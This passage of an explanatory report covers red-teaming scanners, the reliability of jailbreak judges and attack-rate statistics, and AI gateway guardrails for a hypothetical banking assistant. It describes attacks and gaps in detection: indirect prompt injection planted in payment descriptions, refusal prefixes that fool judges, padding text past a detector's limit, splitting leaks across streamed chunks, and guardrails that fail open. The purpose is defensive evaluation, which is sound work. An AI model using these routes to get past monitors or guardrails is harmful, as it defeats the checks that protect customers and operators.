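| What the tester supplies | An endpoint and a choice of probes | An objective, a target and a scorer | A description of the application and its users |
| Usual way of judging | Text matching and small classifiers | Rules, classifiers or a model judge | A model judge |
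| Most useful for | Repeated checks for known weaknesses | Detailed investigation of one kind of harm | Rules specific to one application |
| Main gap | Attacks outside the library | Attacks the attacker model can't devise | Rules missing from the description |

These differences have narrowed. garak now has more adaptive probes, and Microsoft's *PyRIT Scanner* describes packaged tests that run with one command, including a group named after garak. Promptfoo can also generate follow-up attacks until one succeeds or it reaches a limit, according to Promptfoo's *Architecture*.

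The tools' success rates are still not directly comparable. If a multi-turn attack fails nine times and succeeds on the tenth message, its success rate is 100% when the tester counts conversations but 10% when the tester counts responses. A higher rate also does not mean that one scanner's target is weaker, since a stronger attacker or a more lenient judge would raise the rate too.

All three tools have links to model developers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to acquire Promptfoo to expand AI application testing capabilities* (2026) reported the planned purchase in March, and OpenAI promised to keep developing Promptfoo's open-source version. A company that sells models has an interest in how they score, but anyone can inspect the scanners' public code or add tests to them.

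### Agents that plan the tests

Choosing among hundreds of attacks, disguises and detectors takes expertise, and some newer tools give this job to an AI agent. Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026) describe one such agent, made by their company, Dreadnode, in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*. The tester states a goal in ordinary language, and the agent selects from more than 45 attacks, 450 ways to transform a prompt and 130 scorers. It then runs the tests, classifies the findings by severity and writes a report. The tester can then give further instructions, such as to focus on an area where an attack partly worked.

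In Dreadnode's case study, the agent achieved a success rate of about 85% against Meta's Llama Scout without a person writing any code. That rate may be largely due to the attacks and the choice of target. Llama Scout is an open-weight model from 2025, and the agent relied on TAP, a published technique that PyRIT also offers. The case study shows that an agent can assemble an effective campaign, but not that the campaign was better than one an expert would have built with the older tools. Dreadnode's claim that the agent reduces weeks of work to hours is more plausible, though Dreadnode sells the product.

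Agents can also use what they learn about an application. Promptfoo (2025) described a test agent that recorded details such as a patient's ID number in one part of a medical application and used them to test another part. A fixed list couldn't do this, because nobody would know the number before the scan began. Giskard's *Internal Information Exposure* describes a similar change in system prompt extraction, where an agent now tries to obtain the prompt through conversation.

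Using an agent makes scans harder to repeat, because it may choose different attacks next month. A change in the success rate could then come from the model, the agent or the agent's choices. The bank can reduce this problem by saving the attacks that worked and rerunning them as a static test.

### Permission to scan

A scan is a real attack on a working system, so the tester needs permission from the endpoint's owner. Derczynski and colleagues warn that garak can affect live systems and should be used "only with proper authorization". OpenAI's *Red teaming* similarly limits the company's managed testing service to assets that customers own or have express authorisation to test.

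The bank owns its assistant but not the provider's model endpoint, so its own approval isn't enough. It should check the provider's terms and agree with the provider on a time and an account for the test. Otherwise the provider's abuse monitoring could flag the scan as a criminal attack and suspend the account that the bank's customers depend on. A provider may also block part of a scan. Derczynski and colleagues couldn't get full results for the AI company Cohere because its service rejected the toxic prompts.

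If the assistant has tools, a successful test attack could open real disputes or expose real transactions. The bank should therefore scan a separate copy of the application that has invented customers and no connection to live accounts.

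## How far can a scan result be trusted?

Suppose the bank scans the test copy of its assistant, and the detector flags none of 300 attacks as successful. The detector may have misread some responses, 300 tries may be too few, or the attacks may all have targeted the same weakness. The provider may also have replaced the model since the scan.

### When the detector is wrong

In 2024 Brokman and colleagues ran garak, PyRIT, Giskard and Meta's CyberSecEval against four models, then labelled more than 1,000 responses by hand to check the scanners' verdicts. All four scanners made substantial errors. In the worst case, garak's error rate in detecting successful attacks was 37%. Its reported attack success rate in that case was 23%, with a margin of error of 26 percentage points, so the true rate could have been anywhere from zero to almost half.

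The scanners also gave very different results for the same model, partly because they used different attacks. The reported jailbreak success rate on GPT-4o was 55% with garak, 49% with CyberSecEval, 9% with PyRIT and 8% with Giskard. These figures come from 2024 versions of the tools and are out of date, but the causes of the errors remain.

Text matching ignores context. One detector classified a response as a refusal because it contained the word "unethical", although the model had used the word to announce that it would produce unethical content. A detector that looks for refusal phrases can also mistake a refusal for a successful jailbreak. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana, 2026) gives the example of a model that was asked for an advertisement encouraging children to eat laundry detergent. The model warned parents about the danger instead, but the detector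 counted a successful jailbreak because the response contained no standard refusal phrase.

Model judges take account of meaning, but they can misapply their instructions. One judge in the 2024 comparison identified harmful advice in a response but still recorded a failed attack because the response also contained a refusal. Software faults also cause errors. *Agentic Security* (2026) cites a report in PyRIT's public code repository that the tool's scorers counted errors and blocked responses as failed attacks. This makes a target look safer than it is and can also distort scans run through a gateway.

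False positives can outnumber real findings when the target is a strong model. In *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026) sent 97 harmful requests and 1,836 generated variants of them to Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Three classifiers voted on whether each response was a refusal. They flagged 312 cases in which a model appeared to refuse the original request but comply with a variant. Human reviewers confirmed only 19 of these cases (6.1%).

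In 159 of the 312 cases, the variant had lost its harmful intent, so the model did nothing wrong by answering. The reviewers then read the responses in the 135 cases where the intent had survived or was unclear. They found that 94 didn't comply with the request, and they couldn't settle most of the rest. Overall, 89% of a sample of 150 variants kept the harmful intent, compared with 28% of the flagged ones. A well-trained model answers the variants that have become harmless, so they are overrepresented among the apparent failures.

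For variants of requests that the model had originally refused, the success rate works out to about 9% using the classifiers' verdicts and about 0.6% using the human reviewers' verdicts. Repeating the test would not have exposed the problem. When Moshood and colleagues sent the flagged variants four more times, the classifiers again counted about 80% of the responses as compliant. The figure of 19 may also be too low, because the reviewers didn't check responses that the classifiers hadn't flagged.

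### How much the judge changes the result

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four automatic judges on 596 responses that people had already labelled. Precision is the share of flagged responses that are real successes, and recall is the share of real successes that the judge flags. The last column, calculated from Gao's figures, gives the attack success rate each judge would report for these responses.

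| Judge | Precision | Recall | Reported success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three people | | | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier, trained for this task | 83.5% | 97.4% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.0% | 64.8% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0% | 17.4% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88.9% | 5.9% | 3% |

The three model judges are small and old, and Gao didn't tune their instructions, so a current model would probably do better. The test set may also make the classifier look better than it is, because the classifier's developers built the set to validate it. Still, a reader who saw only "3%" or "53%" couldn't tell that both figures came from identical responses.

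Putting a refusal sentence in front of the harmful text also misled the model judges. In Gao's test, they reversed between 39% and 88% of their correct verdicts, while the classifier reversed 0.4%. A model that opens with a refusal and then answers anyway could therefore pass a scan.

Davis and colleagues found that changing only the judge model moved the reported success rate of one jailbreak from 6% to 88%. The judges were small, and each also guided the attack it scored, so the attacks may have differed. They propose showing the judge only the response and having it guess the request. The program then compares that guess with the real request and several decoys. This cut the spread between judges from 82 percentage points to 12, but it missed many responses that did comply. Combining several judges doesn't reliably solve the problem either. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that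 no strategy, including majority voting, clearly matches human judgments best.

The effect of judge errors depends on how often attacks really succeed:

reported rate = recall × true rate + false positive rate × (1 − true rate)

The false positive rate is the share of failed attacks that the judge wrongly counts as successes. Suppose 0.5% of attacks succeed, and the judge detects 90% of those but has a false positive rate of 5%. The scan then reports a success rate of 5.4%, and more than nine in ten of the attacks it flags actually failed. A judge that is good enough for testing a weak model can therefore be nearly useless for testing a model that resists most attacks.

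Even when the same judge scores two models, its errors can distort the comparison. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which attacks succeed against both models 50% of the time and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. The judge can still report a success rate of 60% for one model and 46% for the other, because it counts more failed attacks as successes on the first and misses more successes on the second.

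### Chance and persistence

Even with a perfect detector, a clean scan can miss a real weakness. If each attack independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that all 300 fail is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The bank can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the true success rate is below about 1%. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of attacks, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 attacks without a success.

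If an attack succeeds 1% of the time, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent tries is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A small scan can miss attacks that succeed much more often than that 1%. With three samples per probe, as in the garak scan by Krishna and colleagues, an attack that works one time in ten has a 73% chance of going unnoticed.

These calculations assume that the tries are independent and have the same chance of success, which is often untrue in real scans. The 300 responses might come from 60 prompts with five responses each. If success depends entirely on the prompt, the bank has only 60 independent results, and the upper limit rises from 1% to about 5%. Repeats add especially little information at a low temperature (the setting that controls how often the software picks less likely tokens), because the responses are nearly the same.

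The odds of success also vary between prompts, as garak's hit@k figures can show. In the extreme case, one prompt in a hundred always works and the rest never do, so the success rate stays at 1% however many times the attacker retries each prompt.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, estimate this variation from a limited number of tries and use it to predict what a more persistent attacker would achieve. If S(n) is the share of harmful requests that succeed at least once in n tries, then for a larger number N

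S(N) ≈ 1 − (1 − S(n)) × (n/N)^α

where α describes how the odds are spread, and is small when many requests have almost no chance of succeeding. If 40% succeed within 100 tries and α is 0.4, about 76% should succeed within 1,000. In their tests, predictions from 100 tries missed the measured result at 1,000 by an average of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. They also found that one attack did worse than another on the first try against GPT-4.1-mini but had overtaken it by the fifteenth, so a ranking based on single tries can be wrong for a patient attacker.

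An adaptive attacker bases each try on the results of earlier ones, so the tries aren't independent, and the success rate can be higher than the formula for independent tries predicts. A provider that suspends the account after 20 suspicious prompts would lower the rate.

A jailbreak can easily look more effective than another just because it had more attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a paper that reported an 89% success rate for its own jailbreak and 31% for an established one. The new method had 392 responses per request in which to succeed, while the established one had only one. Even a method with a 1% chance of success per response would succeed at least once in 392 independent tries 98% of the time.

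Chouldechova and colleagues then tested without a jailbreak. They sent 160 supposedly harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, an open-weight model from 2023, 50 times each at a high temperature. The model complied at least once with 83% of the requests. The best jailbreak in an earlier comparison had scored 88% on that model, though with a different judge. Some of the requests were hardly harmful, which inflates both figures. Of ten requests listed as prohibited political activity, Chouldechova and colleagues considered only one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy.

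False alarms also accumulate over repeated tries. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses has a 63% chance of recording at least one false success in 100 tries, if its errors are independent. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in attacks that draw many responses and keep the one a judge rates most harmful. One judge had flagged 6,642 responses collected from several kinds of attack, but people considered only 1,437 of them (22%) harmful. Other judges did little better than chance on these responses, although responses that have already fooled one judge are harder than average to judge correctly.

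A tester can also count an attack as successful only if it works on every try, as *The Great Pretender* (2026) does to identify reliable attacks. An attack with a 50% chance per try succeeds at least once in five tries 97% of the time, but in all five only 3% of the time.

### Thousands of attacks, few techniques

More tries don't help if they all test the same weakness. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied two programs, PISmith and RL-Hammer, that learn to write indirect injections by trial and error. Both attacked the small open-weight model Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. PISmith broke 69% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer broke 33% and collected 4,282.

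He and colleagues retrained one copy of the model on each collection and attacked both copies with three methods that neither had been trained on. The most successful method hijacked the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection in 19 of 40 tasks and the other copy in 11. They repeated the comparison with a second way of training and a second model.

| Model and training method | Hijacked after PISmith training | Hijacked after RL-Hammer training |
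|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 19 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised training | 5 of 40 | 6 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 11 of 40 | 10 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, supervised training | 8 of 40 | 6 of 40 |

PISmith's attacks produced the weaker defence in three of the four comparisons, but only one gap is large, and even that one falls just short of statistical significance on a simple test. On the Llama model, the two collections were also almost the same size (1,783 attacks and 1,671), so those rows provide little evidence about the effect of size. The 40 tasks were also a severe test. He and colleagues chose them because simple attacks had already broken them on the unprotected Qwen3-4B (Zorz, 2026, *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*). The results are weak evidence that a larger collection does harm, but they show that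 it can fail to help.

The likely explanation is repetition. Once a program finds a technique that works, it earns more reward by reusing that technique on new tasks than by looking for another. Both programs had features meant to encourage variety, but superficial changes in wording could satisfy them. When He and colleagues measured how well the techniques in each collection accounted for a set of unseen attacks, the scores stopped improving early in the search.

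PIPETTE, He and colleagues' own program, gets an extra reward for a working attack that uses a new technique. It collected 8,299 attacks on Qwen3-4B, even more than PISmith. After reinforcement learning on those attacks, the model was vulnerable in only 8 of the 40 tasks. A large collection can therefore be useful if it is varied.

A thousand rewordings of one attack tend to succeed or fail together, so a confidence interval that treats them as independent tests is far too narrow. The bank should therefore ask for scan results broken down by attack technique.

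Broad category names can also hide gaps in testing. Moshood and colleagues identified 56 safety claims in the system cards of the two models they tested. Prompts could test 29 of these claims, but the benchmark used in the study had suitable prompts for only 17. A model could therefore do well in a category such as self-harm even if no one had tested a specific claim its developer made about self-harm.

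### Old tests and changed models

Static probes lose value as developers train models on similar attacks. According to He and colleagues, earlier studies found that pre-written injections almost never worked on models trained to resist them. He and colleagues attacked one such model, a version of Qwen3.6-27B with a defence called SecOPD, using a search that could revise each injection over as many as 248 attempts. The search succeeded in 12 of the 40 tasks. Part of that difference comes from the extra attempts and the choice of difficult tasks, so it doesn't measure only how much less effective the older attacks had become. But a scan that replayed only the older attacks could have given this model a nearly perfect score.

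The model can also change after a scan. Schwinn and colleagues left closed models out of their study partly because providers often update or withdraw them without notice. If the bank's server requests a model by a general name, the provider can switch that name to a new version, and the last scan result then applies to a model the bank's customers no longer use. The bank can avoid this by requesting a dated version for as long as the provider offers it.

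A judge that runs on a provider's endpoint can change in the same way. Suppose the success rate rises from 2% to 5% between two scans with the same attacks. The bank can rescore the saved responses from the first scan with the current judge. If the rate for those responses is now also 5%, the judge has probably changed, and there is no evidence that the assistant got worse.

### What a scan report should state

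Chouldechova and colleagues recommend defining exactly what a success rate measures and reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each model and attack method. Gao recommends measuring the judge's precision and recall on a sample that people have labelled. A usable report for the bank would contain at least the following (details are invented).

| Item | What the report states |
|---|---|
| Model version | The dated version of the model and the date of the scan |
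| Settings | The system prompt, temperature, reasoning level, tools and active safeguards |
| Attempts | 60 prompts from eight techniques, five responses each, with rates per response and per prompt |
| Judge | Its name, version and instructions, with its precision and recall on this assistant's responses |
| Human-checked sample | All 12 flagged responses and a random 100 of the 288 unflagged ones |
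| Attacker effort | A fixed list or an adaptive search, the attacker model, the maximum number of tries and any hours of expert work |

The human check has to include unflagged responses to estimate how many successes the judge missed. Suppose the reviewers confirm five of the 12 flagged responses and find no successes among the 100 unflagged ones. At 95% confidence, the 188 responses that nobody read could contain up to six successes. The total is therefore between 5 and 11 successes in 300 responses, or 1.7% to 3.7%, for these particular attacks on this version of the assistant.

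## How does an AI gateway inspect prompts and responses?

An AI gateway can check a prompt before it reaches the model, and a response before it goes back to the application.

### One request through the gateway

Suppose the customer asks again about the March fee. The bank's server assembles the model's input and sends it to the gateway with a key that identifies the application. The gateway verifies the key and finds the rules for that application. In LiteLLM, an open-source gateway, an administrator can make a guardrail run on every request or, in the paid version, attach it to particular keys, according to LiteLLM's *Guardrails*. Other guardrails run only when the application requests them, so they provide no protection if the developer forgets to include the request.

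The gateway then separates the request into its parts, such as the system prompt, earlier turns, the new message, tool results and attachments. This step limits what the checks can read. LiteLLM's *In-memory Prompt Injection Detection* describes a check that can't read audio, video or PDF files. By default, the check rejects any request that contains one, but the bank could let such files through unscanned.

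The gateway then runs its input checks. Some only approve or reject the prompt, while others rewrite it, for example by removing a card number. If the prompt passes, the gateway routes it to a model. These steps can overlap. *AI Gateway Guardrails Overview*, from the gateway vendor TrueFoundry, describes a gateway that finishes any rewriting first, then runs the approve-or-reject checks while the model processes the prompt. If the prompt fails, the gateway cancels the request to the model.

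Running the check during the model call saves time, but the provider receives the prompt before the check finishes. That is acceptable for a suspected injection if the gateway holds back the response until the check is done, as LiteLLM does, but not if the bank wants to keep the text from the provider.

The model first responds with a request to use the transaction tool, and the gateway checks that request before the bank's server runs the lookup. The server's second request to the model now includes the customer's recent payments and goes through the same steps. The gateway then checks the model's explanation of the fee before the customer sees it.

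After each check, the gateway can allow the text, block it, redact part of it, or let it through and log a warning. Cloudflare's gateway returns one error code when it blocks a prompt and another when it blocks a response, according to Cloudflare's *Set up Guardrails*. The bank's server has to turn that error into a message the customer can understand.

Some products flag attacks but don't block them. Google's Model Armor is a checking service, not a gateway, and the software that calls it has to do the blocking, according to Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview*. Microsoft's similar service, Prompt Shields, reports separately whether it detected an attack and whether it filtered one. A bank that chose the "annotate" setting could log many attacks that were detected but still reached the model.

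### Four kinds of check

The simplest check looks for text patterns. Kong, another gateway maker, lets an administrator write regular expressions (formulas that describe strings of characters) to specify which prompts to allow or deny. Patterns work well for text with a fixed form, such as card numbers and access keys, and anyone can see which rule blocked a message. But an attacker can avoid a forbidden phrase by rewording it, and the rule also blocks customers who quote the phrase innocently.

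A similarity check can catch some rewordings. LiteLLM compares each request with a prepared list of known attacks. Kong's *AI Semantic Prompt Guard Policy* describes a version that converts the prompt into an embedding and compares it with the embeddings of allowed and denied texts. These checks catch only attacks that resemble a listed text. They can also mistake a harmless question for an attack, because a customer who asks how the bank protects its assistant from prompt injection may use much the same words as an attacker.

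Developers train a small classifier on labelled attacks and harmless texts to estimate how likely a new text is to be an attack. Cloudflare uses one called Prompt Guard 2, with 86 million parameters. Such a model can detect attacks that nobody has listed, if they are similar enough to its training examples. But it has no information about the bank's rules, so it may miss a customer who politely and falsely claims that a branch manager has approved a refund, because the wording may not look like an attack.

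The fourth kind uses a language model as a judge. The bank can put its own rules in the judge's instructions, so the judge may detect that opening a dispute is unrelated to explaining a fee. In LiteLLM's basic version, the administrator writes the instructions and chooses a word, such as "UNSAFE", that signals a failed check. MLflow, a platform for building AI applications, can return an error with the judge's reason, or remove the offending text and continue. A judge usually takes longer and costs more than the other checks. Like the model it protects, it is also vulnerable to prompt injection, because the hostile text becomes part of its input and could contain instructions aimed at it.

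Gateways often combine these methods. Cisco documents one that can run pattern rules, a remote inspection service and a judge, then apply a final policy to determine the action. But combining products doesn't always add a different detector. TrueFoundry's built-in injection check is Microsoft's Prompt Shields, so a bank that bought both would run the same detector twice.

### How a score becomes a decision

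Most checks other than text-pattern matching produce a score, which the gateway compares with a threshold. The table uses invented scores for a classifier that rates each message from 0 (harmless) to 1 (an attack).

| Customer's message | Score | Threshold of 0.9 | Threshold of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A question about the March fee | 0.02 | Allow | Allow |
| A false claim that the refund rules no longer apply | 0.65 | Allow (wrong) | Block |
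| A scam email, pasted in to ask whether it is genuine | 0.70 | Allow | Block (wrong) |
| A well-known role-play jailbreak | 0.98 | Block | Block |

No single threshold classifies all four messages correctly, because the harmless scam report scores higher than the attempted injection. The bank could instead use two thresholds, blocking at 0.9 and logging at 0.6. Staff would then see both middle messages in the log, but the injection would still reach the model. Another option is to send only messages with scores in the middle range to a judge, which limits the extra cost and delay.

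Many products use named levels instead of numbers, and the names are easy to misread. In Model Armor, "High" means that the filter flags text only when it is highly confident of a violation, so it blocks the least. AWS's *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* uses the level to mean the amount of filtering, so "High" blocks the most. Microsoft's table for its harmful-content filters describes "High" as flagging only the most severe content and also as the "most restrictive" setting, although it would be the least restrictive. An administrator who copied "High" from one product to another could weaken the protection without noticing.

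Google Cloud recommends first logging violations without blocking them, then adjusting the sensitivity levels before turning on blocking. For injection and jailbreaks, it suggests starting at the middle level because the most sensitive one is likely to block many harmless messages.

### Harm filters are not injection detectors

Vendors sell both harm filters and injection detectors as "guardrails". A harm filter looks for dangerous or offensive content, such as violence, hate or help with crime, while an injection detector looks for attempts to take control of the model.

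The merchant's planted payment description might contain an instruction for the assistant to open a dispute. It contains nothing violent, hateful or sexual, so nothing in it should trigger a harm filter. If a customer openly asks how to forge identity papers, the request belongs in a harm filter's crime category, but it contains no trick for an injection detector to find.

Cloudflare's AI gateway shows how a buyer could mistake a harm filter for protection against prompt injection. Cloudflare added guardrails to the gateway on February 26, 2025 (Cloudflare, *Introducing Guardrails in AI Gateway*, 2025). Liao's launch post, *Keep AI interactions secure and risk-free with Guardrails in AI Gateway*, cites OWASP's list of risks as a reason to use them. Prompt injection is the first risk on that list, but the only detector at launch was Llama Guard, a harm filter from Meta, and Cloudflare was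 still planning protection against prompt injection.

Cloudflare's *Usage considerations*, updated on August 27, 2026, lists 13 harm categories that Llama Guard checks and now a separate injection category that Prompt Guard 2 checks. The administrator sets each category to ignore, flag or block. A bank that turned on all 13 harm categories but not the injection category would still have no injection detector. Llama Guard also supports only eight languages, so the bank shouldn't assume that the harm filter works for customers who write in Polish or Arabic.

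An injection detector may catch a jailbreak by its technique, such as role-play, while a harm filter may catch it by the forbidden subject in the prompt or the response. Microsoft, Google Cloud and AWS all detect jailbreaks separately from ordinary harmful content. The bank would need both kinds of filter to cover both open and disguised requests.

### What each inspection point can catch

Microsoft's guardrails can inspect an agent's traffic at four points. The table applies them to the bank.

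| Inspection point | What the check reads | What it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| User input | The customer's message | Direct injections, jailbreaks and requests for the system prompt |
| Tool response | Payment descriptions and other fetched content | Indirect injections |
| Tool call | The action and data that the model proposes | A dispute the customer didn't ask for, whatever caused it |
| Output | The final response | Leaked prompt text and forbidden content |

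The merchant's attack never appears in the customer's message, so even an accurate check of that message can't catch it. The planted text first reaches the gateway in the server's second request, where the payment descriptions appear as a tool result. The gateway can detect it only if its rules cover tool results.

AI gateways often leave some of the text sent to a model unchecked. Kong's pattern check scans only messages labelled as coming from the user. LiteLLM's injection check scans tool results, but its other guardrails can be set to skip them. With two of Bedrock's methods for calling a model, the developer has to tag the text to be checked, and without tags the filter doesn't check any text for prompt attacks. If the bank tagged only the customer's message, the filter wouldn't check the merchant's description.

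There is good reason to exclude the system prompt from inspection, because a filter can mistake it for an attack. In AWS's example of a banking assistant, the developer's instructions can look very much like an attempt to override them, because both tell the model what role to play. LiteLLM has had the same problem with some desktop applications, which send a long system prompt with every request. A strict filter can block that prompt even when the user's message is harmless, so LiteLLM lets administrators exclude it. For the banking assistant, this is fairly safe if the bank wrote the whole system prompt, but excluding tool results is not safe because strangers wrote some of them.

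Microsoft has a separate check for instructions hidden in documents, emails and web pages. It can scan tool responses directly, but this feature is in preview and covers only agents built in Microsoft's agent service. The bank runs its tools on its own server, so it would have to submit fetched text as documents along with the prompt. Within Microsoft's service, an agent's guardrail completely replaces the one on its underlying model, so a strict model guardrail doesn't protect an agent that has a weaker one.

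Microsoft also offers "spotlighting", which encodes documents in a different format to mark them as less trustworthy than the user's message or the system prompt. This is meant to make the model less likely to follow a planted instruction that the detector missed, but it doesn't detect attacks itself. Spotlighting is off by default. It makes documents longer, and the model sometimes mentions the encoding in its response, which can confuse users.

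A gateway can check for system prompt extraction twice, by looking for the attempt in the input and for the leak in the output. In November 2025 AWS added "prompt leakage" detection to the standard tier of Bedrock Guardrails (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds support for coding use cases*, 2025). The documentation defines prompt leakage as a user prompt designed to reveal the instructions, not as the leak itself. A customer who works out the refund limit through ordinary questions may never send such a prompt.

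A gateway has both the real system prompt and the response, so it can compare them to check for leaks. Jawad and Brunel's five-word filter worked this way, though translations often got past it.

### One message or the whole conversation

Gradual escalation is hard to detect one message at a time because each message may look acceptable. Model Armor inspects every prompt and response independently and keeps no history. A gateway doesn't necessarily need to store the chat to do better, because the bank's server sends the earlier turns with each new request and the gateway can check them all together.

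Kong's products use both approaches. The sample configuration in Kong's *Only deny messages about a specific topic* compares the whole conversation with a list of forbidden subjects. Kong's *AI GCP Model Armor* recommends keeping the default of sending only the last user message to Google's service, "for highest accuracy".

One likely reason is that each request resends the earlier messages. If a check wrongly flags the customer's third message and the gateway scans the full history, the fourth request will fail too because it contains the same message. The customer is then stuck until the chat restarts. Checking only the newest message avoids this, but it loses the context that would reveal an escalation across messages.

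Even the full history covers only one chat. To connect questions that a customer asks in several chats, the gateway has to store information about earlier requests, as AdvGuard does within a session. This information must include what the customer wrote, or at least a numerical summary of it. Model Armor discards text after checking it unless the administrator turns on logging. Discarding the text is better for privacy but rules out this kind of detection.

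### Streamed responses

Chat applications usually stream a response, showing the words as the model produces them. Checking the complete response is too late, because the user has already read most of it. The gateway has to delay the text, check it in pieces, or pass it on without being able to block it.

AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes two of these choices. By default, Bedrock holds each piece of the response until the check finishes. In asynchronous mode, it sends text immediately and cuts off the rest if a check finds a problem. It can't mask personal information in that mode, presumably because the customer may already have received it.

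| Product and setting | What happens to a streamed response |
|---|---|
| AWS, default | Bedrock checks each piece before releasing it |
| AWS, asynchronous | Bedrock releases each piece at once and stops after it finds a violation |
| Cloudflare, gateway address | The gateway holds the full response, checks it and sends it all together |
| Cloudflare, general API address | The gateway streams everything and only logs the result of the check |
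| TrueFoundry | The gateway runs no output guardrails |

The two Cloudflare rows describe the same product. If a developer set a category to "block" and sent requests to the general address, the prompt check would still work, but the product would not block any streamed responses.

Smaller pieces reach the customer sooner but give the check less text to examine. Kong's *AI AWS Guardrails Policy* uses 50 tokens as an example and notes that smaller pieces also mean more calls to the checking service. AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026) gives a default of 50 characters for Bedrock's agents. The refund rule used earlier, "Refund any fee below £40 without asking a manager", is 50 characters long with its full stop. If that sentence leaked, it would be split across two pieces unless it started at the beginning of one, and a check that read each piece alone might recognise neither part. Including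 some of the previous text in the next check would help, but the same words would be checked twice.

Google Cloud added support for streamed text later, as a preview on May 12, 2026, according to its *Model Armor release notes*.

### Long inputs

The bank's assembled input can also be too long for a detector. Several help pages, a list of transactions and an hour of chat might come to thousands of words, but small classifiers usually accept far fewer. Cloudflare cuts long text into pieces and checks each separately. As with streaming, a cut can split an attack across two pieces, and overlapping the pieces reduces that risk.

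Checking a document in more pieces also creates more chances for a false alarm. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless pieces and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one piece in about 18% of harmless 20-piece documents. A threshold that works well for short questions may therefore block too many long documents.

Model Armor instead limits its injection detector to 10,000 tokens. According to Google Cloud, the service still reports any match it finds in a longer text, but if it finds none, it returns "skipped" rather than "no match". If the bank's gateway blocks only when it receives a match, it will treat skipped text as clean, and an attacker who can add text to a help page can make the page exceed the limit.

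### When the guardrail itself breaks

A guardrail can time out or crash like any other software. If the gateway fails closed, it blocks the request, so an outage at the checking service also takes down the bank's assistant. If it fails open, customers notice nothing, but attacks go through unchecked, and anyone who can make the check time out can get past it.

If Cloudflare's checking model doesn't respond, the gateway blocks the request when at least one category is set to "block". If categories are only set to "flag", the request proceeds unchecked. LiteLLM blocks the request by default if its injection check can't be completed, though the administrator can change that.

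TrueFoundry's guardrails have three modes. "Enforce" blocks violations and any request the guardrail couldn't check. "Enforce But Ignore On Error" blocks violations but lets requests through when the guardrail fails, and "Audit" blocks nothing. TrueFoundry suggests starting with Audit, moving to Enforce But Ignore On Error, and using Enforce where the rules are strict. Enforce But Ignore On Error is a reasonable default for an assistant that only answers questions. If the assistant can also open disputes, the bank could let general questions through when the guardrail fails but block tool calls that would change something.

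Guardrails can also disappear without an error. An administrator who updates a Cloudflare gateway through its programming interface must send the complete settings each time. If the update leaves out the guardrail section, Cloudflare turns the guardrails off and deletes their configuration. The assistant would keep answering customers normally, so the bank should regularly send a harmless test message that the gateway is supposed to block.

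## How many attacks do gateway guardrails catch, and at what cost?

In September 2026 the software company Red Hat tested two guardrails, a pattern filter and a small classifier built on Microsoft's DeBERTa language model, on the same mixture of hostile and harmless prompts from public datasets. The classifier caught five times as many attacks as the filter and wrongly flagged fewer harmless prompts.

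| | Pattern filter | DeBERTa classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks caught | 16.5% | 82.3% |
| Harmless prompts let through | 96.7% | 97.7% |
| Overall accuracy | 51.1% | 88.9% |
| Median delay | 14 ms | 45 ms |
| Mean delay | 15 ms | 122 ms |
| 95th-percentile delay | 21 ms | 294 ms |

Red Hat stresses that tests need harmless prompts, because a guardrail that blocks everything gets a perfect score on a test of attacks alone. Accuracy can mislead even on a mixed test. The published rates imply that about 57% of the test prompts were attacks, so a guardrail that blocked everything would have been right about 57% of the time. That is more accurate than the pattern filter, which Red Hat calls marginally better than a coin flip.

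The classifier's 82.3% may overstate its performance on new attacks, because public collections of attacks are an obvious source of training data and classifiers tend to do better on attacks they have already seen. The test also used standalone prompts, so it doesn't show how well either guardrail would find a merchant's instruction in a list of payments.

### Why most alerts can be false

Suppose the bank's gateway receives one million requests, of which 0.1% are attacks (an invented share). At the rates Red Hat measured, the classifier would catch about 823 of the 1,000 attacks. It would also flag 2.28% of the 999,000 harmless requests, or about 22,800, so only about 3.5% of the requests it flagged would be attacks.

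In Red Hat's test, 97.9% of the prompts that the classifier blocked were attacks. The classifier and its error rates are the same in both cases, but attacks are far rarer in the bank's traffic. This is called the base-rate problem. If d is the detection rate, f the false positive rate and a the share of requests that are attacks, then

share of alerts that are real = d × a / (d × a + f × (1 − a))

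When attacks are rare, the share of alerts that are real attacks depends much more on the false positive rate than on the detection rate. If the classifier caught every attack, that share would rise only from 3.5% to 4.2%. If it kept its current detection rate but raised a tenth as many false alarms, the share would rise to about 27%.

If the gateway only logs alerts, the bank's staff would have about 23,600 to read, which would take nearly 400 hours at one minute each. If it blocks the requests instead, customers would have at least one message wrongly blocked in about one in five harmless ten-message chats, assuming the classifier's errors are independent.

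Many comparisons of guardrails report an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged prompts that are attacks) and recall. F1 depends on how common attacks are, so the DeBERTa classifier, which scored 0.89 in Red Hat's test, would score about 0.07 on the bank's million requests. A buyer therefore can't use a published F1 score to predict how many false alarms a guardrail will produce.

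### Detection at a tolerable false positive rate

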